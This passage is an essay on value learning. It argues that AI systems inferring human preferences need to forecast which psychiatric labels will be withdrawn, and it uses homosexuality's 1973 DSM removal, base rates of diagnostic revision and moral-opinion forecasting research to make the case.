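# Forecasting which present-day judgments of disorder or irrationality will be revised

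## Why a system that learns human values needs to know which labels will last

Value learning is the area of AI research that tries to build systems that infer what people want from what they do, say or approve of, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. People's mistakes make this difficult for such a system, called a value learner. Someone who finishes a whole box of chocolates may have wanted to, or may have slipped, and a value learner that can't tell the difference can't determine whether to buy another box or hide the next one. It needs some prior idea of which behavior counts as a mistake, and the obvious source is human judgment.

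A label is a judgment, held by experts or by most people, that a condition is a disorder or that a kind of choice is irrational. Professional bodies withdraw some labels, narrow others, move a few to a different heading and occasionally bring one back. A revision is any such change that can be dated and checked. A label is fragile if there is a high estimated probability that its holders will withdraw or sharply narrow it within a stated period. A system that learns human values and adopts a fragile label will treat as a malfunction something that the same experts may soon describe as a preference. If it could identify the fragile labels, it could at least be less confident in its conclusions, or ask. Whether anyone can identify those labels early is a forecasting question, and the natural first case is homosexuality, which American psychiatrists listed as a mental disorder until 1973.

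### One behavior, many sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes the problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a score for every action in every situation) from observed behavior. Most methods in the field assume that people act optimally apart from random noise. Because real people also make systematic errors, the paper models a person as two components. The reward *R* is what the person wants. The planner *p* maps a reward to a policy *π*, a complete rule for what the person does in each situation, and includes all of the person's good sense, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy and has to choose among the planner-reward pairs compatible with it, which are those where *p*(*R*) = *π*.

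Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit an observed policy *π*. For any reward function, a planner that ignores its input and always returns *π* fits perfectly, which proves the first theorem. More observation does not help, because the setup already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The possible damage is also large. Whatever policy a system follows without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function on which its regret, the shortfall from the best it could have done, is at least half of the worst possible.

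The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They find that some absurd pairings of values with a way of choosing are about as simple as any pairing compatible with a person's behavior can be. Three of these pairings fit any behavior. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another describes a perfectly rational person whose only wish, at every moment, is to do exactly what he is doing. The third describes a person who hates everything he does and always picks the option he considers worst.

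The sign flip is a worse problem for present purposes. The planner −*p* does with *R* whatever *p* would do with −*R*, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. The flipped pair predicts the same behavior and takes barely more code, but it describes a person who wants the exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language, since one can always invent a language in which the sensible answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations can be written briefly. They conjecture, with qualitative arguments, but do not prove that the pair most people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, though the sign-flip result does not depend on this conjecture.

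They illustrate the flip with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants the money and has worked out the odds, the call is good play. If she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and has taken his confidence as proof that he holds the better cards, the call is a mistake, because she will probably win. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand. A machine built to serve Alice should help her win under the first reading and lose under the second, and which reading it adopts depends on whether somebody counts the call as a mistake.

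An observer could soon resolve any doubt about a real Alice, for example by watching her when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this, but reply that an observer who reads people this way is already making many assumptions about them.

A psychiatric label can play the same role as the poker odds. Suppose a man in 1970 lives with his male partner and turns down a psychiatrist's offer of treatment. If a value learner doesn't treat homosexuality as a disorder, it will infer that he is doing what he wants. If it does, it may count his refusal as another symptom and infer that he wishes to be heterosexual but that his illness keeps him from acting on the wish. His behavior is consistent with both inferences, so it can't show which one is right.

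### Why borrowed judgments are tempting

People can tell what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These normative assumptions are beliefs about what people value or which of their choices are mistakes, and they cannot be derived from behavior. The two researchers propose using people's agreement.

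A diagnostic manual looks like a highly respectable, ready-made source of such assumptions. The two most important are the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes, and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Specialists argue over the entries, the text is public, and it covers the behavior that would be hardest for a value learner to interpret.

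But the agreement is less complete than it looks, and Armstrong and Mindermann list the evidence themselves. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. A judgment of someone's rationality therefore depends partly on the judge's culture and history, and on the decade in which it is made.

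### How homosexuality ceased to be a diagnosis

The World Health Organization first included mental disorders in the ICD in 1948, in the sixth edition, and homosexuality was among them. The entry classed it as a sexual deviation and presumed an underlying personality disorder (Cochran, Drescher and colleagues, 2014, *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*). In the United States, the first DSM listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in 1952, and the second moved it to the sexual deviations in 1968.

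Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces the American labeling of homosexuality as a disorder largely to psychoanalysts, who based their theories on their own patients. Outside the clinic, surveys by Alfred Kinsey and his collaborators showed that homosexual behavior was much more common than psychiatrists believed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men with those of 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971 and won a place on the program.

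In the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the proposal for change, considered what the conditions in the manual had in common. He concluded that a disorder must regularly either cause the person distress or come with some general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexuals were "quite satisfied" with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself did not qualify as a disorder. If falling short of what society considers optimal were enough, he added, the manual would also have to include celibacy, vegetarianism and racism. He also said that the change did not declare homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality.

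The trustees voted on 15 December 1973, with thirteen in favor, two abstaining and four absent, according to Time's *An Instant Cure*. Opponents led by the psychoanalysts Charles Socarides and Irving Bieber then petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. The New York Times reported in April 1974 that 5,854 members, or 58 percent of those casting ballots, had supported the trustees' position, while 3,810 had opposed it and 367 had abstained. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, put the number of eligible voters at 17,910, so about 56 percent took part and roughly a third of those eligible voted for the change. The eight psychiatrists wanted the vote annulled because a gay rights group had conceived and paid for a letter to members that leaders of the Association had signed.

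The label disappeared in stages. The trustees had replaced it with a narrower diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose homosexuality troubled them or who wished to change it. The third edition of the DSM renamed this "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Critics asked why short people unhappy about their height did not also have a disorder, and in 1987 the Association dropped the remaining diagnosis. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality itself from the ICD in the tenth edition, approved in 1990, but kept an ego-dystonic category. In 2014 Cochran and colleagues, the WHO's working group on the subject, were still recommending that it delete that category.

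Professional opinion changed more slowly than the manual. Four years after the members' vote, Time's *Sick Again?* reported a survey in which 69 percent of responding psychiatrists still considered homosexuality usually a "pathological adaptation". These were only the first 2,500 replies to 10,000 questionnaires, and people who feel strongly may well have answered first. Even so, anyone who polled the experts in 1977 would have found that most still supported the old label.

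Accounts differ on how much evidence and politics each contributed to the removal of homosexuality from the DSM. Bayer (1987), in *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry*, records the dissidents' charge that their leaders had capitulated to threats and pressure. Drescher, who thinks the decision was right, considers activism its most important catalyst. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, point out that no single discovery prompted it. Once psychiatrists accepted both the data on non-patients and Spitzer's definition of disorder, they could agree to remove the entry while still disagreeing about whether homosexuality was desirable. Spitzer (1981), in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, came to describe the whole dispute as one about a value judgment on heterosexuality. Both the evidence and the value judgment matter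 to a value learner, because it could learn from data that many gay men were content and functioned well, but not that contentment and functioning were the right test.

Acting on the old label harmed particular people. In 1974 two psychologists, Rekers and Lovaas, published a behavioral treatment for what they called deviant sex-role behavior in a young boy. When the journal reconsidered the paper decades later, it issued a statement of concern that defended the work partly by saying that the DSM still classified homosexuality as pathological at the time. *The weight of harm*, a reply to that statement, objects that the American Psychiatric Association had already removed the diagnosis in 1973.

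### Three signs that a label might be fragile

Three features of this case could serve as warning signs in other cases: the condition harms nobody else, objections to it rest on disgust, and the people given the label reject it. All three were visible before 1973, though none was as clear then as it looks now.

The first consideration is harm. In 1969 a task force of the National Institute of Mental Health, chaired by Hooker, concluded that society's hostility to homosexuals was out of proportion to any danger they posed, and Time reported the finding. According to Lapsley, in *Liberal Heterosexism*, the Nixon administration thought the full report too liberal and held it back until 1972. In a CBS poll, however, a majority rated homosexuality more dangerous to society than adultery, abortion or prostitution, and Socarides argued that the survival of society itself was at stake. The task force's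 conclusion about danger did not settle the medical question even for its own members, who still wrote of treating adults and of reaching children early enough to prevent the condition. Spitzer's test covered the person's own distress and functioning but not danger to others.

The same poll is the plainest evidence of disgust. CBS News, looking back at its 1967 documentary, reports that two in three Americans regarded homosexuals with "disgust, discomfort, or fear". But that figure combines three reactions, and it measures the attitudes of the public, not of the psychiatrists who applied the label. Showing that the psychiatric case rested on disgust also requires examining what remains of it without the revulsion. Frank Kameny, an astronomer and gay rights campaigner, attempted this in a 1965 essay that Burroway (2013) reprints in full in *The Daily Agenda for Saturday, May 11*. Kameny argued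 that what remained was a set of unrepresentative patients and a circular definition, with a "disguised moralistic judgement" underneath. Jeremy Bentham had already traced the hostility to antipathy in the eighteenth century. The label's defenders did have other arguments. Socarides appealed to evolution and to the suffering he saw in his consulting room.

That suffering also bears on the labeled people's own view. Kameny's group, the Mattachine Society of Washington, had resolved by 1965 that homosexuality was "not a sickness, disturbance, or pathology in any sense". Yet Drescher notes that some gay organizations of the period accepted the illness model because it seemed kinder than the charge of immorality. In Time's *Are Homosexuals Sick?*, Socarides quoted patients who refused to call themselves normal. Each side could cite gay people who agreed with it, but both samples were skewed because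 unhappy people go to psychiatrists and confident ones join campaigns.

A diagnosis of mental illness also casts doubt on a person's judgment, and therefore on their objections to the diagnosis. Kameny (1972), in *Gay Proud and Healthy*, complained to psychiatrists that homosexuals had been "the people least consulted" about their own condition. The American Psychiatric Association did not formally declare that homosexuality implied no impairment in judgment or reliability until its *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (December 1973). A value learner trained on the manual of 1968 would have had grounds to discount what homosexuals said about themselves, which was the testimony it most needed.

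Hooker's comparison, the Mattachine resolution, the CBS poll and the task force's findings were all available at least four years before the trustees met, but it is easy to find signs in a case once one knows how it ended. The page of the DSM that the trustees amended also listed fetishism, pedophilia, transvestitism, exhibitionism, voyeurism, sadism and masochism, and Spitzer doubted whether mild voyeurism met his test. Could a careful reader in 1970, with that page and nothing published later, have predicted which entry would be removed first?

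## What counts as a revision, and how often revisions happen

Suppose someone in 1970 had predicted that psychiatrists would drop homosexuality as a diagnosis within ten years. In 1980 he could have claimed success, because the American Psychiatric Association had removed it from its list of disorders in 1973. A skeptic could have replied that the 1980 manual still included a narrower diagnosis and that many psychiatrists had not changed their minds. Both would have had their facts right, but the forecast was too vague to settle the argument. Nobody can work out how often such forecasts come true without first agreeing on what would make one true.

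### Writing a forecast that can be scored

A usable forecast specifies the label, the predicted change, the body whose decision counts, and the deadline. It also needs rules for awkward cases, because most arguments start there.

Fetishism, which shared a page with homosexuality in the 1968 manual, makes a good exercise. The current DSM, a 2022 text revision known as DSM-5-TR, still contains "fetishistic disorder", but reserves it for people whose fetish causes them significant distress or impairs their functioning. A bad question about this label would be:

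> Will experts stop thinking of fetishism as a mental illness?

This doesn't specify which experts, and it has no deadline. One person could already answer yes, since someone who is content with a fetish has no disorder under the present criteria. Another could answer no, since the diagnosis is still in the book. A better question is longer and duller:

> By 31 December 2036, will the American Psychiatric Association have published a version of its diagnostic manual, under any title, with no separate diagnosis for fetishism? The answer is "no" if the Association has only renamed the diagnosis, rewritten its criteria or folded it into a broader one that mentions fetishism. A leftover category for "other" sexual disorders does not count as a separate diagnosis. A committee's recommendation does not count until the Association publishes the change.

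The forecaster answers with a probability, which anyone can score once the deadline has passed. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A forecaster who gave a diagnosis a 10 percent chance of being removed scores 0.01 if it stays and 0.81 if it is removed.

Other people might have a different question about the same label, such as whether the Association will tighten the criteria. They should ask it separately, because the two answers may differ.

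### Deleted, narrowed, moved, renamed or restored

Deletion is a less simple kind of revision than it looks, because the Association can delete a diagnosis without anyone deciding that the condition is harmless. Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, used to appear in the DSM's section on autism. The Association removed it from DSM-5 after researchers found its genetic cause, and some American insurers then refused to pay for treating the psychiatric symptoms that go with it. The committee planning the next DSM recounts this in its strategy paper, which Andy (2026) excerpts at length in the forum post *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*. The committee worries that the same could happen with Alzheimer's disease as scientists come to understand it better.

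The deletion of homosexuality as a disorder in 1973 gave a value learner reason to treat a gay man's choices as his preferences, but the deletion of Rett syndrome gave it no reason to think that anyone wanted the symptoms. A forecast meant for a value learner therefore has to exclude deletions that only move a disorder to another branch of medicine.

Narrowing keeps the label but applies it to fewer people, usually by requiring distress, as the Association did with homosexuality in 1973. This has the same effect as deletion for people who are content, but a value learner still can't tell whether those who are unhappy suffer from the condition itself or from the way other people treat them. Forecasters also need a numerical threshold for "sharply narrowed". They could require that at least half of the people who met the old criteria fail the new ones, which researchers can check by diagnosing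 one group of patients under both.

In the eleventh edition of the ICD, the World Health Organization replaced "gender identity disorders" with "gender incongruence" and moved the diagnosis from the mental disorders to a chapter on sexual health, as Human Rights Watch's *Peru Walks Back Anti-Trans Guidance in Health System* (2024) explains. Trans people can still use the diagnosis to obtain medical care, but it no longer implies that their minds are disordered, which is why the move matters to a value learner. A new name alone would not matter if the same people still qualified and the diagnosis were still listed among the mental disorders.

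Restoration, in which a body brings back a label it had dropped, is harder to illustrate. Peru seemed to provide an example in May 2024, when its official gazette, El Peruano (2024), published a decree adding seven diagnoses from the ICD's tenth edition to the country's essential health insurance plan, under the heading "person with a mental health problem". Five concerned gender identity, including transsexualism, and the other two were fetishistic transvestism and ego-dystonic sexual orientation. El Comercio reported that the health ministry told critics that gender and sexual diversity are not illnesses and that it only wanted to guarantee full insurance cover for mental health care. The ministry also pointed out that the tenth edition was still in force in Peru.

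The ministry was right on that last point. Peru had made the tenth edition official in 2002 and had not yet replaced it, so the decree used old labels in a new way but did not bring back any that the country had dropped.

After hundreds of people protested, the ministry announced on 25 June that it would stop listing trans people as mentally ill (Reuters, *Peru to stop labeling transgender people as mentally ill*, 2024). A resolution from Peru's Ministry of Health (2024) ended the use of all seven codes and introduced new ones for gender incongruence under sexual health. But two days after the announcement, Human Rights Watch noted that the decree was still in place, although the ministry had said it would not apply it. Anyone who asked in May whether Peru would "withdraw the label" by the end of June would have needed to specify whether they meant the codes or the decree.

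### Who decides, and how long it takes

Expert groups recommend changes to the ICD, the World Health Organization's member states adopt the new edition at the World Health Assembly, and each government then decides when its own hospitals will switch. The Assembly approved the change to trans diagnoses in 2019, as Brasil de Fato noted in its coverage of Peru. Colombia adopted the eleventh edition only in August 2024, through its Ministry of Health's *Resolución Número 00001442 de 2024*, which also set a transition period. American insurers still use codes from a version of the tenth. One revision can therefore have many dates, so forecasters have to choose whether to predict the Assembly's vote or a particular country's practice.

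The DSM belongs to a single professional association, the American Psychiatric Association, which makes the date of a revision easier to determine. The Association's board has traditionally appointed a task force to write each new edition, and the work is slow. Planning for DSM-5 began in 1999, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, and the book came out in 2013. Since then the Association has also accepted proposals between editions, so in principle a diagnosis can be removed before DSM-6. Anyone can use its online portal to suggest adding, changing or deleting a diagnosis if they supply a scholarly review of the evidence. Nitin Gogtay, one of the Association's deputy medical directors, says on its podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders* that a standing committee of experts judges the proposals.

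The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 2026) announced five papers by a committee under Maria Oquendo, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee wants a "living" manual, published mainly online and updated as evidence arrives. It expects updates "likely on an annual basis", according to the extracts that Andy posted. Gogtay was more cautious on the podcast, saying the committee still had to work out the right frequency. The committee also proposes renaming the book the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, so a careful forecast should cover the manual "under any title".

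The Association plans to invite people who have lived with a diagnosis to sit on its committees and help write the descriptions (Christensen, 2026, *Radical changes could be coming to 'psychiatry's bible'*, CNN). The committee is also setting up focus groups of patients and caregivers. This larger role for patients could slow deletions as well as speed them up. Some patients will want to be rid of a label, but others depend on one for their treatment, as the insurers' response to the removal of Rett syndrome showed.

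None of this has a fixed timetable, according to KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026), which adds that past revisions came about every 15 years. The new name seemed settled by May, since Psychiatric News (2026), the Association's newspaper, wrote that the manual "will be renamed". In August, however, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described Oquendo's task as drawing up a road map.

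The debate over postpartum psychosis, a severe illness that can follow childbirth, suggests that the DSM is still slow to change. The manual still doesn't list it as a separate diagnosis, so clinicians have to record it as a type of mood disorder or brief psychotic disorder. In September, Aftab (2026), in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis*, used this omission to attack the DSM's whole revision process as "a convoluted bureaucratic contraption". A month later, Mirhom (2026), in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, argued for including it in the next update. Both psychiatrists want to add a label, which wouldn't count as a revision here, but a proposal to delete one has to go through the same process.

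The publishing schedule affects the probabilities. Suppose a diagnosis has a 10 percent chance of deletion at each new edition, and editions appear every 15 years with no changes in between. A five-year forecast should be about 10 percent if an edition is due in that period, and close to zero otherwise. If the Association spread the same risk evenly over annual updates, every five-year forecast would be about 3.5 percent.

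That calculation assumes that more frequent updates leave the overall risk unchanged. They could raise it, because a successful critic would no longer have to wait a decade for the result. They could also lower it, because a committee that meets every year can put off a difficult decision until the next meeting. The online portal has taken proposals for deletions for years, and deletions have not become common, which is some reason not to expect a sudden increase. Until the Association publishes a schedule, a forecast for ten years or more is safer than one for two or three, because it depends less on when the next version appears.

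### Why famous reversals cannot give a base rate

A base rate is the share of labels in a defined group that a body revises within a given period. It is the obvious starting point for a forecast about any single label, before the forecaster considers harm, disgust or anything else particular to the case. Calculating it requires counting the labels that lasted as well as those that were revised.

Lists of famous reversals leave out the diagnoses that were never reversed. An author who wants to show that psychiatry has often been wrong collects homosexuality, hysteria and a few other embarrassing diagnoses, and has no reason to collect the hundreds that nobody has tried to remove. If such a list contains 20 cases, the base rate could be 20 out of 40 or 20 out of 2,000. People also remember the reversals that followed a public struggle and that they now regard as progress, so the lists tend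 to miss diagnoses that disappeared because clinicians hardly ever used them.

The remedy is to choose the group first and then follow every member. The 1968 DSM named eight sexual deviations, including homosexuality. The American Psychiatric Association withdrew homosexuality within six years. The other seven are still in DSM-5-TR in some form, so after more than half a century one in eight has been withdrawn.

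If narrowing a diagnosis also counts as a revision, the Association has revised all eight. The 1968 manual had no detailed criteria for these conditions, whereas the modern one separates an unusual sexual interest from a disorder, which requires something more, such as distress, impairment or acting on the interest with someone who has not consented. The base rate for the same page is therefore 12.5 percent or 100 percent, depending on whether narrowing counts.

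Even the lower figure is probably too high for the manual as a whole, because this page comes to mind only for containing the most famous reversal. The page also has only eight entries. An unbiased count has to start with all the entries in an edition.

### What the fuller counts show

The team that prepared DSM-5 counted 172 specific disorders in the fourth edition, published in 1994, and 157 in the fifth. The team had added 15 disorders, eliminated two and merged 50 others into 22. The two it eliminated, sexual aversion disorder and a diagnosis for people who use several drugs at once, are not among the well-known reversals.

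Two out of 172 is 1.2 percent in 19 years. With only two events, the true rate is very uncertain, and a range from about 0.1 to 4 percent would be reasonable even if the diagnoses had changed independently of one another. If mergers count as well, 52 of the 172 disorders, or 30 percent, lost their separate entries. But most people with a merged diagnosis still had a disorder afterward, with only its name and boundaries changed, so the 1.2 percent figure is the better guide to whether the Association will stop calling something a disorder.

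These totals depend on how one counts. The two eliminations don't include Rett syndrome, although Oquendo's committee describes it as removed. Christensen counts more than 300 distinct disorders in DSM-5-TR, about twice the team's figure for DSM-5, and too few disorders were added later to account for the gap. Anyone quoting a base rate should say which list it comes from, because counting every subtype separately could halve the rate even though the Association's revisions were the same.

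The comparison of totals also hides the fact that the team added far more disorders (15) than it eliminated (two). This fits the psychologist Nick Haslam's argument in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder* (2016) that successive editions of the DSM have stretched the idea of a mental disorder "horizontally" to new kinds of suffering and disability, and "vertically" to milder cases of the kinds it already covered. If he is right, a forecast that a label will disappear goes against the manual's general trend. Such a forecast may still be reasonable, but it needs evidence specific to that label.

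Haslam's thesis about milder cases can be tested. In *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, Boysen (2011) compared the wording of the criteria for 81 disorders from one edition to the next, and classed each change by whether more or fewer people could in theory meet the criteria. The changes tended to make the criteria more inclusive. But looser criteria may add very few patients if nearly everyone who meets the new version already met the old one.

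To check what happens with actual patients, Fabiano and Haslam (2020) gathered 123 studies for *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*. In each study, researchers had diagnosed the same people at the same time under two consecutive editions, with the editions ranging from DSM-III in 1980 to DSM-5 in 2013. For each comparison, Fabiano and Haslam divided the later edition's rate of diagnosis by the earlier edition's, a method they explain in The Conversation. If 20 people in a sample had a disorder under the old criteria and ten under the new, the ratio would be 0.5. The design is strong because only the criteria differ between the two diagnoses.

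The 476 ratios averaged 1.0. *Kaleidoscope* (2020), a column in the British Journal of Psychiatry, concluded that on the whole the manual had become neither looser nor stricter. This is evidence against the part of Haslam's own thesis that concerns milder cases, at least as far as the diagnostic criteria are responsible. It doesn't test the part about the spread to new kinds of disorder, because a new diagnosis has no earlier rate to compare.

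The study also can't give a base rate for deletions, because a deleted diagnosis has no criteria in the later edition to compare. An average of 1.0 doesn't show that the rates of individual diagnoses stayed the same, since the Association could have halved some and doubled others. The result does support a neutral starting assumption about direction. A forecaster who knows only that the Association is about to rewrite some criteria has no good reason to expect fewer people to meet them afterward.

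Medicine outside psychiatry appears to have a much higher base rate of reversal. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 articles that tested a practice already in use. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, while 138 upheld the practice and the rest were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) covered just over 3,000 trials, so about 13 percent were reversals.

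Neither percentage measures the share of all medical practices that are wrong. Researchers rarely go to the expense of a large trial unless they already doubt a treatment, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results, so the 40 percent applies to a selected group of practices. The 13 percent is lower mainly because the 3,000 trials include tests of new treatments, which were not yet established practices that a trial could overturn.

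Overturning a treatment also differs from overturning a diagnosis. A trial can show that a drug doesn't prolong life, and nearly everyone already agrees that the drug was meant to do so. The dispute over homosexuality was partly about how to define a disorder, which no trial can settle. The medical studies give a rough idea of how often established experts are wrong when someone fairly tests a doubtful practice, but most psychiatric labels are never tested that way.

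If a forecaster knows only that a label is in the DSM, the most defensible starting estimate of its chance of outright withdrawal is around 1 percent per edition. This figure is based on a single pair of editions and would be a poor estimate for any label already in dispute. But it is low enough that calling a label fragile requires signs that are much more common among withdrawn labels than among those that lasted.

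## The first sign: no harm to others

A forecaster should need strong evidence to call a diagnosis fragile when it starts with about a 1 percent chance of being withdrawn in each edition. The obvious thing to check is whether the condition harms others. When it hurts nobody except perhaps the person who has it, critics can ask who the victim is, and the label's defenders may struggle to answer. The page of the 1968 DSM that listed homosexuality allows a small test of this sign, because the list is fixed and was written before anyone could know what would happen to each entry.

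### What became of the eight deviations

Homosexuality, fetishism, transvestitism and masochism need not involve anyone except the person and a willing partner. Pedophilia, exhibitionism and voyeurism all involve someone who has not consented or, in the case of a child, cannot. Sadism can belong to either group, depending on whether the partner consents. The table compares the 1968 entries with the separate diagnoses in the eleventh edition of the ICD (ICD-11) and in DSM-5-TR.

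| 1968 entry | Unwilling victim? | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | No | None | None |
| Fetishism | No | None (residual category) | Fetishistic disorder |
| Transvestitism | No | None (residual category) | Transvestic disorder |
| Masochism | No | None (residual category) | Sexual masochism disorder |
| Sadism | Sometimes | Coercive sexual sadism disorder | Sexual sadism disorder |
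| Pedophilia | Yes | Pedophilic disorder | Pedophilic disorder |
| Exhibitionism | Yes | Exhibitionistic disorder | Exhibitionistic disorder |
| Voyeurism | Yes | Voyeuristic disorder | Voyeuristic disorder |

ICD-11 has a residual category called "paraphilic disorder involving solitary behaviour or consenting individuals", where "paraphilic" refers to unusual sexual interests. Clinicians may use it only if the person is markedly distressed by the interest itself, or if the behavior carries a significant risk of injury or death. Distress that comes only from other people's rejection, or from fear of it, does not count. A contented fetishist whose behavior carries no such risk therefore has no disorder under ICD-11.

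Judged by ICD-11, the sign seems to work very well. Of the eight conditions, the four without a victim have no diagnosis of their own, the three with a victim still do, and sadism has one only in its coercive form. If the World Health Organization had chosen four of the eight at random for removal, the chance of choosing exactly those four would have been 1 in 70.

The American manual gives a much weaker result, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. This ratio measures how much more often a sign appears among revised labels than among labels that lasted. Harmlessness to others appears in the only label withdrawn and in three of the seven that lasted. Because only one label was withdrawn, the estimate is extremely uncertain.

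The two manuals differ less in practice than they appear to in the table, because DSM-5-TR also requires distress, impairment or an unwilling victim before an unusual interest counts as a disorder. A value learner that followed either manual would treat a contented fetishist's behavior as a preference. But a forecaster who had predicted the end of the separate diagnosis would have been right about only one of the manuals.

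### Why the fit is partly circular

The specialists who drafted this part of ICD-11 used harm and consent as criteria for deciding which diagnoses to keep, so it is unsurprising that the surviving diagnoses involve harm or a lack of consent. The match mostly confirms that the drafters followed their own criteria. The odds of one in 70 mean little, because they assume that the diagnoses were selected at random.

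The table still provides some evidence. Robert Spitzer's 1973 test left out danger to others. Someone who predicted then that classifiers would start considering harm to others would have been right about the World Health Organization and partly right about the American Psychiatric Association. But that prediction would have been about the criterion, and most of the table follows automatically from the criterion. The eight rows are therefore closer to one or two independent observations than to eight.

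A fairer test needs to measure harm separately from the outcome, across many issues, and preferably before the outcome is known. Researchers in Stockholm have built something like this for public opinion on moral questions. They study what ordinary people condemn, which is only part of what "label" covers here, but they have published numerical forecasts and checked them.

### How to survey an argument

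The group's moral argument theory rests on four assumptions, which Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, set out:

1. People regularly hear arguments about moral issues, from one another or in the media.
2. Arguments from harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
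3. People broadly agree on which arguments support which position, including positions they reject.
4. An argument is more likely to change someone's mind if it is of a kind that the person cares about.

If one side of an issue has the better arguments from harm, violence, fairness and liberty, it can win converts across the political spectrum. Its opponents win converts mainly among conservatives, so opinion should drift toward the first side. The researchers call the size of that side's lead in these four kinds of argument its argument advantage.

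Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, using 98 moral questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. They recruited 568 Americans online, about half liberal and half conservative. Participants first answered a question, such as whether they favored the death penalty for murder. They then saw a list with one randomly chosen argument of each kind, such as "someone is denied his or her rights" for fairness. They ticked every argument that supported their answer, and then every argument they would expect from someone who had answered the other way. About 110 people rated each question.

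If a participant thinks that fairness and harm support "yes", she has ticked two of the four relevant kinds, so "yes" gets ½. If she thinks that only liberty supports "no", then "no" gets ¼. The advantage of "yes" is ½ − ¼ = 0.25, and the issue's score is the average over all participants. Scores can run from −1 to 1, but when Eriksson and his coauthors collected ratings for 27 opinions, the averages ran only from −0.24 to 0.28, so an advantage of 0.25 is large.

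People don't appear to simply tick more boxes for their own side. If they did, the score would be useless, because it would measure how popular an opinion already was. The scores that Eriksson and colleagues calculated from liberals alone and from conservatives alone had a correlation of 0.92, so an opponent of gay marriage can evidently see that fairness is an argument for it.

### Why opinion should drift

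*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes the process with a small mathematical model. In each period, a person has a small probability *d* of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. A conservative who hears an argument for an opinion different from his own switches to it with probability *s*, whether or not it has the advantage. A liberal switches with probability *s* if the new opinion has the advantage, but with probability (1 − *a*)*s* if his current opinion has it, where *a* is the size of the advantage.

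Let both camps start with the same share *p* holding the advantaged opinion. Among conservatives, equal numbers switch in each direction, so nothing changes at first. Among liberals the share rises by

*d* × *s* × *a* × *p*(1 − *p*).

Once the opinion is more common among liberals than among conservatives, conservatives hear the advantaged side more often and begin to adopt it too. If *q* is the proportion of liberals in the population, and *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion, the conservative share rises in each period by *d* × *s* × *q* × (*l* − *c*). Conservatives therefore change their minds mainly because they keep meeting liberals who have already changed theirs.

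The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when 50 percent of people hold the opinion and small when almost nobody or almost everybody does. Support therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. It also rises faster when the advantage is larger.

The assumption about persuasion has some experimental support. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked Americans to rate their views on nine issues from −100 to 100, and asked again a week later. Just before the second round, some participants read a short argument on each issue. Among the 375 participants analyzed, arguments from harm and fairness moved conservatives by an average of 5.7 points and liberals by 5.6. Arguments from authority, loyalty and purity moved conservatives 4.5 points in the intended direction. Liberals who read them shifted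 5.5 points the other way, but this was not reliably different from the drift of about three points among liberals who read nothing. The effects were small and were measured within minutes, so it is unknown whether the new opinions lasted.

### From an argument score to a percentage

To turn the theory into forecasts, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, work with the logit of an opinion's support. If *y* is the share of people who hold the opinion, logit(*y*) is the natural logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*). This straightens the S-shaped curve into a line and keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 percent. The equation is

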